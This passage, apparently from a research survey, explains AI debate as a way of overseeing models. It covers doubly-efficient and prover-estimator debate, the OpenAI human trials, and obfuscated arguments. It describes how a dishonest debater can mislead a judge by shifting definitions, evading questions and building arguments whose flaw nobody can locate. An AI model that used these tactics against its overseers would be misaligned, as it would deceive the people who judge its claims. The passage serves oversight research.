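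The model represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. Some steps of a computation are ordinary calculations, and others are questions to the oracle, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. When the judge asks the oracle a question, people answer it. When a debater asks one, it uses its training to predict what people would answer, and it may lie about its prediction. Only the judge's questions count towards the human time used.

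In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, including her prediction of each human answer. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks the oracle at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins. A dispute about a million steps takes one exchange instead of the 20 rounds needed with halving, because Alice has committed to all the steps in advance.

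This saves the judge work only if the judge can look up one part of a long record without reading the rest. The paper combines this access with cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. To question a separate copy of a language model, it is enough to ask again with the earlier messages deleted.

The honest debater now has a realistic amount of work. If the claim is true, Alice runs the computation once. If it is false, Bob runs it once and looks for a place where Alice's record differs from his. The halving version also meets the requirement, because although Bob re-runs the disputed stretch in every round, each stretch is half as long as the last, so his total work is at most about two full runs.

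A single debater is not enough when some steps of the computation are questions to a closed box. Complexity theorists showed decades ago that one untrusted party can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but that result needs a precise mathematical description of every step, which a closed box does not provide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get round this by having two debaters compete, so that Bob can point to the bad step and the judge can check it by asking the box.

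The protocol covers two kinds of problem. In the first kind, the AI follows instructions that someone has already written. In the paper's example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, the instructions tell the AI to search the literature, exclude studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. In the second kind, the AI devises its own solution, as long as there are instructions for checking it. Alice might propose the plan for the review herself and justify each part, and the debate would then be about whether the plan and justification pass the check. The efficiency guarantee applies once Alice has a solution, and doesn't cover the work of finding a good one.

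#### When human answers vary

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the paper also covers an oracle whose answers are random, as if each question went to a different person. For each question, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. To choose the answer, she and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, add the two, and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as either of them is honest. The answer is yes if the result is no greater than Alice's probability, and the computation continues from there.

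This solves the problem of the 1,000 heads, because Alice no longer chooses how the coins land. She can cheat only by stating a false probability, which Bob can challenge. If he challenges her claim that three in four people would find a flaw in a certain study, the judge asks many people and compares the share who say yes with 75%.

Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over a long computation, so the theorem applies only if the final result is not too sensitive to them. Formally, if every probability changes by at most δ, the chance that the computation ends in "yes" must change by at most K times δ, for some number K. Suppose the computation uses 1,000 people's answers to a yes-or-no question. The share who say yes hardly changes if a few answers change. But whether the number of yeses is odd or even changes whenever one answer does, so no realistic protocol could settle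 it reliably.

The main costs are as follows, apart from constant factors. The letter l stands for the length of a question to the oracle.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed human answers | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full record with cross-examination, fixed human answers | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Full record with cross-examination, random human answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

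If K is fixed, the number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the computation, but this saving disappears if K grows as fast as the square root of T.

The constant factors are far too large for practical use. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge. For a computation of only a million steps, asking a person every question in it would take fewer answers. The guarantee is also weak, since a debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and one with a false claim at most 40%. Reaching 99% reliability by majority vote would take more than a hundred debates. The theorem was meant to show how the work required grows with the length of the computation, and a tighter analysis might reduce these figures greatly. The researchers also had a computer check a version of the proof with different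 constants.

#### Steps that people can judge

All of these results require that the full computation could, in principle, consist of steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, explains why this may be a serious restriction. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps that people can't follow. A version that people could follow might exist but be far too long to write out.

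For example, suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. Alice and Bob could use 2,000 if Alice wrote out her 1,000 steps, Bob picked the wrong one, and Alice expanded just that one. But this works only if Bob knows which step is wrong. If neither debater knows, Alice's argument is obfuscated, and Bob may have to check all 1,000 expansions. The proofs for doubly-efficient debate avoid this difficulty by having the honest debater go through the whole human-checkable version.

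### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures debates by how much the judge must read. It considers yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. A question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate transcript together, that the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read. The transcript can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

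No protocol can get the number of bits the judge reads below log₂ n if every bit of the n-bit input can affect the answer. A judge who reads three bits has one possible place to look first, two second and four third, which makes seven in all. A judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2^k places it might ever look. Every input bit must be among them, since otherwise that bit could change the answer without the judge detecting it. For a million bits of input, the judge must read at least 20.

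The upper limit comes from a protocol much like the one in which Alice writes out every step. Suppose a circuit of s gates, each combining two bits into one, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob named, and three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

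A second protocol works like a walk down a claim tree. The debaters start from the circuit's final gate. At an "and" gate, the debater who says that the result is false points to a false input. At an "or" gate, the debater who says that the result is true points to a true one. They continue until they reach a single bit of the original input, which the judge reads. Counting the judge's reading, the number of steps is the circuit's depth plus one, so the debate is short for a shallow circuit, but the first protocol does better on a deep one.

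The paper's main theorem is that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n. This class is PSPACE plus a reference sheet of polynomial length that may depend on the size of the question but not on its content. So if a fast judge can settle a problem by debate, it can do so after reading very little.

To prove this, the researchers apply cross-examination to the judge's work. In an ordinary debate, a fast judge might read the whole transcript and then run a calculation of m gates to decide who won. In the new version, Alice also writes out that calculation, and Bob names a gate in it that he says is wrong. The judge reads only log₂ m + 3 bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read hardly helps, because it would still need to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

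According to the paper, an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is a little low, because 20 is the minimum and the number the theorem guarantees depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If the calculation needed n³ gates, the formula would still give only 63 bits. Most of those bits spell out the location that Bob has named, and the judge then has one gate to check.

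But the debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether so little reading is enough when their computing power is limited, and whether real language models would show the same pattern. The theorem therefore shows how little a judge may need to read if the debaters do everything else perfectly, but it doesn't address how hard their part is.

### Disputes that software already settles

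Similar protocols are already used in computer security. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation of computation, in which a client hires several servers to run a program and is guaranteed the correct result if at least one server is honest. If the servers disagree, a binary search finds the first step at which their results differ, and the client runs only that step. At each midpoint of the search, the servers send hashes, short strings computed from the memory contents that are practically impossible to forge, so the client doesn't have to read gigabytes of memory. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a working prototype for Windows programs. Blockchain services called optimistic rollups now use the same idea. They run transactions away from the main blockchain and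 post the results to it. If a participant challenges a result, the two sides bisect the record of the computation until one instruction remains, which a program on the main blockchain checks. Arbitrum, one of these services, deployed a new dispute protocol called BoLD on Ethereum on 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that a successful false claim could let an attacker steal about $10 billion in assets, and that an honest participant would need at most about 60 transactions to defend them, with one week to complete the challenge.

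### What mechanical steps have that arguments lack

Even some computer programs are not mechanical enough for this to work without extra effort. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural network training. Its protocol first finds the training step at which two companies' results diverge, and then the single operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

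Two honest companies could get different results because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Different chips add in different orders, and the protocol would treat the difference as proof that one company had cheated. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that forces every chip to use the same order, which made training and running a small Llama model about 60% slower.

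Informal arguments rarely have only one correct next step. Two honest researchers studying the effect of free school breakfasts might choose different comparison schools, both for good reasons, and get different results. A search for the first point where their work diverges would end at that choice, and a judge would be wrong to assume that one of them must have made an error.

A program's memory also contains everything from its earlier steps that can affect the later ones. This is why Alice can describe the midpoint completely and the judge can check a step without knowing how the program reached it. But a person's summary of the first half of an argument usually leaves out assumptions, doubts and the exact senses of words, and the second half may depend on any of these. Each half can then look sound on its own even though the whole argument is not.

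The step that the judge ends up checking is also self-contained. The judge can check payment 700,000 using only the payment, the balance before it and the rule for addition. But the judge would have to know what else happened in the city that year to check the claim that nothing else explains a rise in attendance.

Finally, Bob could say which half of the payments was faulty because he had run the program and knew the correct balance at every point. With an informal argument, he has no program to run. He may have good evidence that the conclusion is false but not know what the argument should have established by the halfway point.

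## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found rules to counter several dishonest tactics, but none that solved this problem.

### Trials with human debaters

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the trials of late 2019. The debaters were researchers and paid contractors who knew more physics than the judges. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other tried to win with a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube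 with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the results. Many of these workers rushed, but the debates remained unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one and could question the debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a screening test that judges in later trials had to pass. They had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected attentive judges who still needed the debaters' help.

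The dishonest debaters avoided straight answers by pretending not to understand questions, replying with questions of their own, and steering the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, then objected to the other's claims. A debater could accept an objection or contest it. The next round dealt with only one contested objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

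Dishonest debaters could also mislead with true statements by breaking a problem down in an unhelpful way, so that each claim was correct but together the claims pointed to the wrong answer. An honest opponent who had to attack a single claim could not find a false one. The researchers added a question to every round about which answer to the main question was better, given the sub-answers. The honest debater could choose to argue about that question instead of a single claim.

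Another tactic was to keep returning to the same pointless question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. A further rule deducted a small part of a debater's score each time they chose the next point of dispute. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can regain those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one who keeps questioning a sound argument loses points each time without finding a mistake.

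Debaters also needed to state probabilities, which gave them a reason to be overconfident. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. The honest debater then scores about 0.02 points less than the dishonest one in each of the 98 cases and about 5.3 points more in each of the other two, finishing roughly 8.6 points ahead.

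### Cross-examination

Shifting definitions were harder to stop, and the short format made the problem worse because 250 characters are too few to explain an unfamiliar concept precisely. One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater, here called Alice, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. Her argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses.

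| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | Does not follow, because the air no longer takes up room under water |
| The ice and the air together | False | Would follow |

If Bob, the honest debater, attacks the claim about displacement, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he attacks the inference, she says she meant the ice and the air. The judge concentrates on the step Bob attacked, and it looks sound. Bob can try to explain that Alice needed the other meaning elsewhere, but in the trials this did not work reliably within the space allowed.

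Cross-examination fixes the meaning of an ambiguous phrase before Alice knows which meaning she will need. The researchers let Bob question a copy of Alice from the moment she wrote the sentence, with no knowledge of what came later. He asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, Bob attacks the inference, and if it says both, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. He can quote the copy's answer to the judge, so Alice can't switch to the other meaning.

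The copy might try to evade the question by answering at random. To catch this, Bob can ask several fresh copies, perhaps ten, the same question and show the judge two contradictory answers. If each copy chose its answer by tossing a fair coin, the chance that all ten would agree is only 1 in 512. If a copy refuses to answer, Bob can quote the refusal to show that Alice is being evasive. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob chooses to quote.

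Barnes told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that she had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might use. A debate can branch in too many ways for that. Questioning an earlier copy has much the same effect, because it commits Alice to the details of her argument but makes her state only the few that Bob asks about. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Alice's midpoints can then be too large for the judge to read, because Bob can question her about single pieces of them.

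Researchers can easily make such a copy of a language model, but not of a person, so trials with human debaters used substitutes. In one, the players went back whenever Alice gave an answer Bob hadn't expected, settled the meaning, and replayed the debate from there. In another, they brought in a teammate of Alice's who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. A losing player could use the first method to stall forever, so it depends on good faith, and trials that use it can't show how well cross-examination would work against a determined cheat. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game this creates in training has no stable solution, because a dishonest debater has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

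### The flaw that nobody can locate

All these rules assume that Bob knows where Alice's mistake is. Barnes found an exception while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that the distances were equal if friction was ignored, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not say which step was at fault.

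Her reason for rejecting the conclusion was about energy, but the false argument was about pressure, so what she knew did not help her look for the flaw. Barnes and Christiano think this mismatch is common. An expert often reaches an answer through a shortcut or an intuition that a layperson can't check, and the layperson's version of the argument may be quite different.

They also describe how to make such arguments on purpose. Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She asserts both the sub-claim and that it implies her answer. When Bob challenges either assertion, she splits it in the same way. She can do this without knowing which of her statements are false.

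Suppose Alice argues for a false claim, F, using a claim, A, that neither debater can settle. She says that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because logicians count "if A then F" as true whenever A is false. Alice can split both statements again with another unsettled claim, B, to get four statements, only one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false. Bob knows that F is false, but he has an even chance of choosing the wrong branch at each of the ten levels.

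Suppose an argument has 1,000 sub-claims, all of which must hold, and the judge can check any one of them without error. If exactly one is false, an opponent who challenges a sub-claim at random will pick it in one debate out of 1,000 on average, and Alice will win the other 999. The chance of picking a false sub-claim rises quickly if the argument contains more of them.

| False sub-claims among 1,000 | Chance that one random challenge finds one | Sub-claims to check for a 90% chance of finding one |
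|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 900 |
| 10 | 1% | About 205 |
| 100 | 10% | 22 |

The scoring rule for probabilities doesn't help much. Bob can honestly give each sub-claim a 99.9% chance of being true while Alice claims near certainty, but he scores better than she does only in the one debate in 1,000 that reaches the false sub-claim. A heavier penalty for being caught would also fall on sound arguments when the judge makes a mistake. If a win earns one point, a loss must deduct at least 999 points to stop Alice from gaining points on average. With that penalty, a debater with a flawless argument would lose about nine points per debate on average if the judge wrongly rejected just 1% of true sub-claims.

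The table assumes that one error is enough to make the argument fail. Li and colleagues show how much this matters with their example in which a majority of published papers must support an assumption. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support it when no majority does. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one supposedly supporting paper at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper can make the claim false, and Bob may have to check all 50. Later protocols therefore reject arguments that a few small errors would overturn.

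### Why the judge cannot reject such arguments on sight

A judge who refused long arguments with many necessary steps as suspicious would also refuse some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano compared argument trees for several of their physics questions, looking for features that would separate obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and found that the honest trees were long too. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half complete, and many of those claims, if wrong, could each have undermined the conclusion.

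The debaters also disagreed only slightly about any single claim. At the ends of the honest trees, the widest gap was between a debater who gave a claim a probability of about 100% and one who gave it 96%. Yet if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

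The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. One debater says errors are rare enough to trust the argument, and the other says there is probably an error somewhere but can't point to it. The steps the judge checks are all correct in a sound argument and almost all correct in an obfuscated one. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proposed cannot tell true from false arguments of this delicate type, so it rejects both.

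Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and says that no factors lie below X and none lie above it. Bob has a test that proves she is wrong, but he doesn't know the factors, so he can't say which half of her claim is false. Alice can reply that his proof must also contain a mistake that she can't find. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the proof behind his test. The absence of known errors would then count in favour of his argument but not hers.

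Bob could try the same reply in other debates, and argue that neither he nor Alice would notice an error in claims like hers. But he has to convince the judge, and his reasons may be hard to put into words. A judge who doesn't know the field also has no sense of which arguments in it are reasonable. Barnes said on AXRP that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

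One remedy that works is to write out the whole argument in terms the judge can follow, as in doubly-efficient debate, but this limits debate to arguments short enough to write down and search. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only what they could have checked with that power. This shrinks the reach of debate from the complexity classes PSPACE or NEXP to MA, the class of questions with a proof of manageable length that a fast checker can verify using random choices. A debate could still save the judge a great deal of reading, but the judge could not rely on it to verify an argument too large for the debaters to search.

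### Whether it happens in practice

There is little evidence that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, and they published trees for three. But they had not systematically shown these to other experts to see whether anyone could find the flaw. In the 2021 interview, Barnes said that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the method works. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. That is a fair description of the Bernoulli debate, but it does not show how often obfuscation would happen.

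In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to join a larger test that was under way, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes for the final round. The update she and Christiano published in December gives no win rates. The published trees contain only tens of claims, so a patient expert could check them all. The trials therefore show what an obfuscated argument looks like, but the case that one could defeat any feasible search rests on the constructions from logic and number theory.

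Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their 154 debates between people about short stories. They point out that, unlike in the OpenAI trials, their debaters wrote free text instead of following a recursive structure, could support their claims with verified quotations, and answered questions from the judge. They also note that the OpenAI team ran small experiments on tricky questions to find the limits of debate, whereas their own aim was to learn whether debate helps with supervision.

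The quotations probably matter most. Bob had the whole story, about 6,300 words and punctuation marks on average, and could look up anything Alice said about it. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, which leaves little room for a large tree of claims. These results are good evidence that obfuscation isn't a constant hazard in short debates about a text that both sides can search, but they provide little evidence about a 1,000-step argument in which nobody can look up the answers. Michael and colleagues also note that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, and they recommend watching for obfuscated arguments in debates on harder questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists the problem as a subject of active research.

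Michael and colleagues suggest two ways for a judge to limit the damage. The judge can report low confidence when a debate is confusing. This requires judges to know when they are confused, and the judges in their study were overconfident when they felt most certain. Alternatively, the judge can decide for a debater only if that debater has positively proved the case. Alice could then no longer win just because Bob missed her mistake. But the judge would also have to stop treating an unrefuted argument as sound, and a short debate relies on that inference to settle a long argument.

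## Protocols that require arguments to tolerate small errors

A debater can win with an obfuscated argument because the honest opponent has to point to a faulty step that he can't find. In two newer protocols, he has less to do. In one, he states how likely each sub-claim is to be true. In the other, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. Both protocols have stricter requirements for the debater who makes the argument, because she can win with a reasonable amount of computation only if her conclusion still holds despite small errors in its sub-claims. The guarantees are theorems that cover trees of sub-claims of any depth, but the computation required rises steeply with depth.

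### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the first of these protocols in 2025. Alice, the prover, answers the main question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities and never chooses what to attack. Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. A debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
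2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. His estimates may depend on one another, so he can say that exactly one of ten sub-claims is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities provisionally makes each sub-claim true or false, and the aggregation rule turns the results into a verdict on the claim above. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
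5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the bottom of the tree, Alice names a direction once more and the judge rules on the last claim. She gains or loses the difference between that ruling and Bob's estimate.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow by a fixed factor from one round to the next, so the judge's ruling counts most.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a software change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer can reasonably doubt such code without being able to name a bug, and the protocol lets Bob doubt an argument in the same way.

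For example, suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument that splits each claim into ten, three levels deep, ending in 1,000 leaves. The argument needs every leaf to be true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each of its ten sub-claims a 90% chance. Alice picks one sub-claim, and Bob gives each of the ten claims below it a 99% chance. She picks one of those, and he gives each leaf below it a 99.9% chance. If Alice says that his last estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. If Bob had to identify the false leaf instead, Alice would win 999 debates out of 1,000.

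Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell, on average, in which direction they are wrong. To prove that Bob can manage this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, then correct him whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors. A limited number of corrections is enough, so the finished strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's. But each correction uses the true answers, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure in practice. The theorem therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

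The tree must also be narrow, because Bob's work grows exponentially with its width. He has to represent a probability for every combination of answers, which means 1,024 combinations for ten sub-claims and about 6 × 10^29 for 99.

The debaters also need the same knowledge. When a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes two copies of one model, or two similar models. He thought Alice couldn't hide a flaw from a similar Bob who could see her reasoning or the information she used, but that a stronger Alice could.

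### Stability and the two guarantees

The protocol must also let Alice win when she is right. Suppose all 1,000 leaves are true and Bob is lying. He can give the same estimates as before, from 0% for the main claim to 99.9% for the leaf. These are consistent with each other, so Alice can't catch him on the way down, and at the leaf she gains only 0.001. An honest Alice therefore averages 0.001 from the judge's ruling, compared with zero for a dishonest one, and it would take a very large number of debates to tell them apart.

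Bob can do this because his error shrinks by a factor of ten at each level. Stability limits how fast it can shrink. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its sub-claims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times ε. With ten sub-claims that must all hold, ρ is 10. If ρ is lower, a lying Bob must make a larger error on at least one sub-claim, which Alice can then choose.

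An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the corrected July 2026 version. The original definition used conditional probabilities, so it assumed that each of Bob's estimates would be nearly right regardless of the answers to earlier sub-claims. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim, so it allows for correlated errors.

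Linked errors can do much more damage. Suppose a claim needs the support of most of 99 papers, and 66 support it. Bob says there is a 40% chance that some group of 17 of those 66 is wrong, which would leave only 49. If he treats all 66 as equally suspect, his estimate for each paper is about 10 percentage points too low, but his estimate for the main claim is 40 points too low. Alice can challenge only one paper, so she gains only from the smaller error. The ratio between the two errors, about 4, is the value of ρ for this argument.

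The original definition also required errors to get smaller on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving described an argument in which Bob, if he believes each sub-claim with 90% probability, should believe the main claim with about 95%. If errors can be linked, no rule whose outcome depends on the sub-claims can promise this, because ρ is always at least 1. The corrected theorem lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and reduces Alice's guaranteed reward accordingly. (The main text of the corrected paper still has the old definition, and the new one is in an appendix.)

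If Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and can split every claim in a stable way, completeness guarantees her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Soundness limits what she can earn by lying. For any strategy she adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. This limit applies even if her arguments are unstable, so instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, though an honest Alice can lose her reward because of it.

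With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, Alice earns at least 1/256 per debate if she is always right. If she is right 80% of the time, Bob can hold her to about 1/320. Training would have to detect that difference, which is less than a thousandth of a point. But the minimum honest reward is known in advance, so developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an early attempt to train models with this protocol, using reading-comprehension questions about passages of up to several thousand words. Both debaters were copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and stronger models judged the leaves. Over up to 100 rounds of training, Bob's accuracy on sub-claims stayed around 60%, and Alice behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with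 the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou call this failure structural and conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't necessarily produce behaviour that models can learn. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. The models were small, and Guan and Hou trained Bob on the judging models' labels for sub-claims, not through competition for the protocol's rewards. The trees were also shallow, and none of the arguments was designed to be obfuscated. The study is a useful warning that models may be unable to split claims sensibly, but it doesn't show how the protocol would handle a long argument.

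### A random choice in place of estimates

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that also requires stability but doesn't need Bob's estimates. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims and declares each one true or false. Her declarations, combined under the aggregation rule, must give the answer she is defending, or she loses at once. If Bob then shows that the argument is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice also loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one. After d levels, the judge rules on the one remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if she declared it correctly.

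Bob calculates the sensitivity from Alice's declarations and the rule. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's declarations on that set would overturn the main claim. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1 and the total weight of all the sub-claims is as small as possible. That smallest total is the sensitivity, ρ. The corrected paper on prover-estimator debate shows that it equals the ρ in the paper's definition of stability. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

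The weights need not be equal. Suppose the claim about free school breakfasts requires that the attendance data are accurate and that at least five of nine comparisons with other cities show the same effect. Alice declares that the data are accurate and that all nine comparisons agree. An error in the data would overturn the claim on its own, so that sub-claim has a weight of 1. Five comparisons would have to be wrong to overturn it, so each comparison has a weight of 1/5. The weights total 2.8, so Bob checks the data 36% of the time and each comparison 7% of the time.

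If Alice's main claim is false, the sub-claims she declared wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them would overturn her answer. This set has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of them, even though he doesn't know which ones are wrong. If he does pick one, Alice must defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. Over d levels, Bob therefore reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

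The same calculation shows why one random check catches a lie about published papers roughly one time in four. If Alice declares that 66 of 99 papers support her, 17 of those declarations must be false to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to a ρ of about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If she declares that only 50 support her, one false declaration is enough to overturn the majority, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. The next table gives the value of ρ^d when every level of the tree has the same sensitivity.

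| What Alice declares about 99 sub-claims | Rule | ρ | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 are true | Majority | About 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 66 are true | Majority | About 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 50 are true | Majority | 50 | 125,000 | 15.6 billion |
| All 99 are true | All must hold | 99 | 970,299 | 941 billion |

The last row also gives the number of leaves in the full tree. At depth three with ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 147 debates have at least a 90% chance. The judge then checks 147 leaves instead of as many as 970,299. An honest Alice wins all of these debates if the judge makes no mistakes, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. She has to answer 99 sub-claims at each level, or 297 in one debate.

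This is a large reduction, but ρ^d still grows exponentially with depth. At depth ten, even a ρ of 4 means about a million debates. Calculating the weights can also take a lot of computation, since a complicated rule might have nearly 2^q critical sets. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everyone has agreed on beforehand. For a majority vote, Bob can find the weights with one division.

#### Comparing the guarantees

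The newer protocol's guarantee holds in the worst case, so it covers every individual question. If Alice's answer to a question is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of exposing her. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions, so training could produce an Alice who is honest on nearly all questions but still wins with false answers to a few.

In the newer protocol, honesty is also a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt whenever she changes hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect training towards a dominant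 strategy to be much more stable, though nobody has yet tested this for their protocol.

Even when honesty is the dominant strategy, its advantage can be small. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, a liar may win 63 debates out of 64, so if a win is worth one point and a loss nothing, a liar earns up to 0.98 points per debate, compared with 1 for an honest debater. Developers could run many debates on each question or punish losses heavily, but heavy penalties also hurt honest debaters if the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

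### A limit on any such protocol

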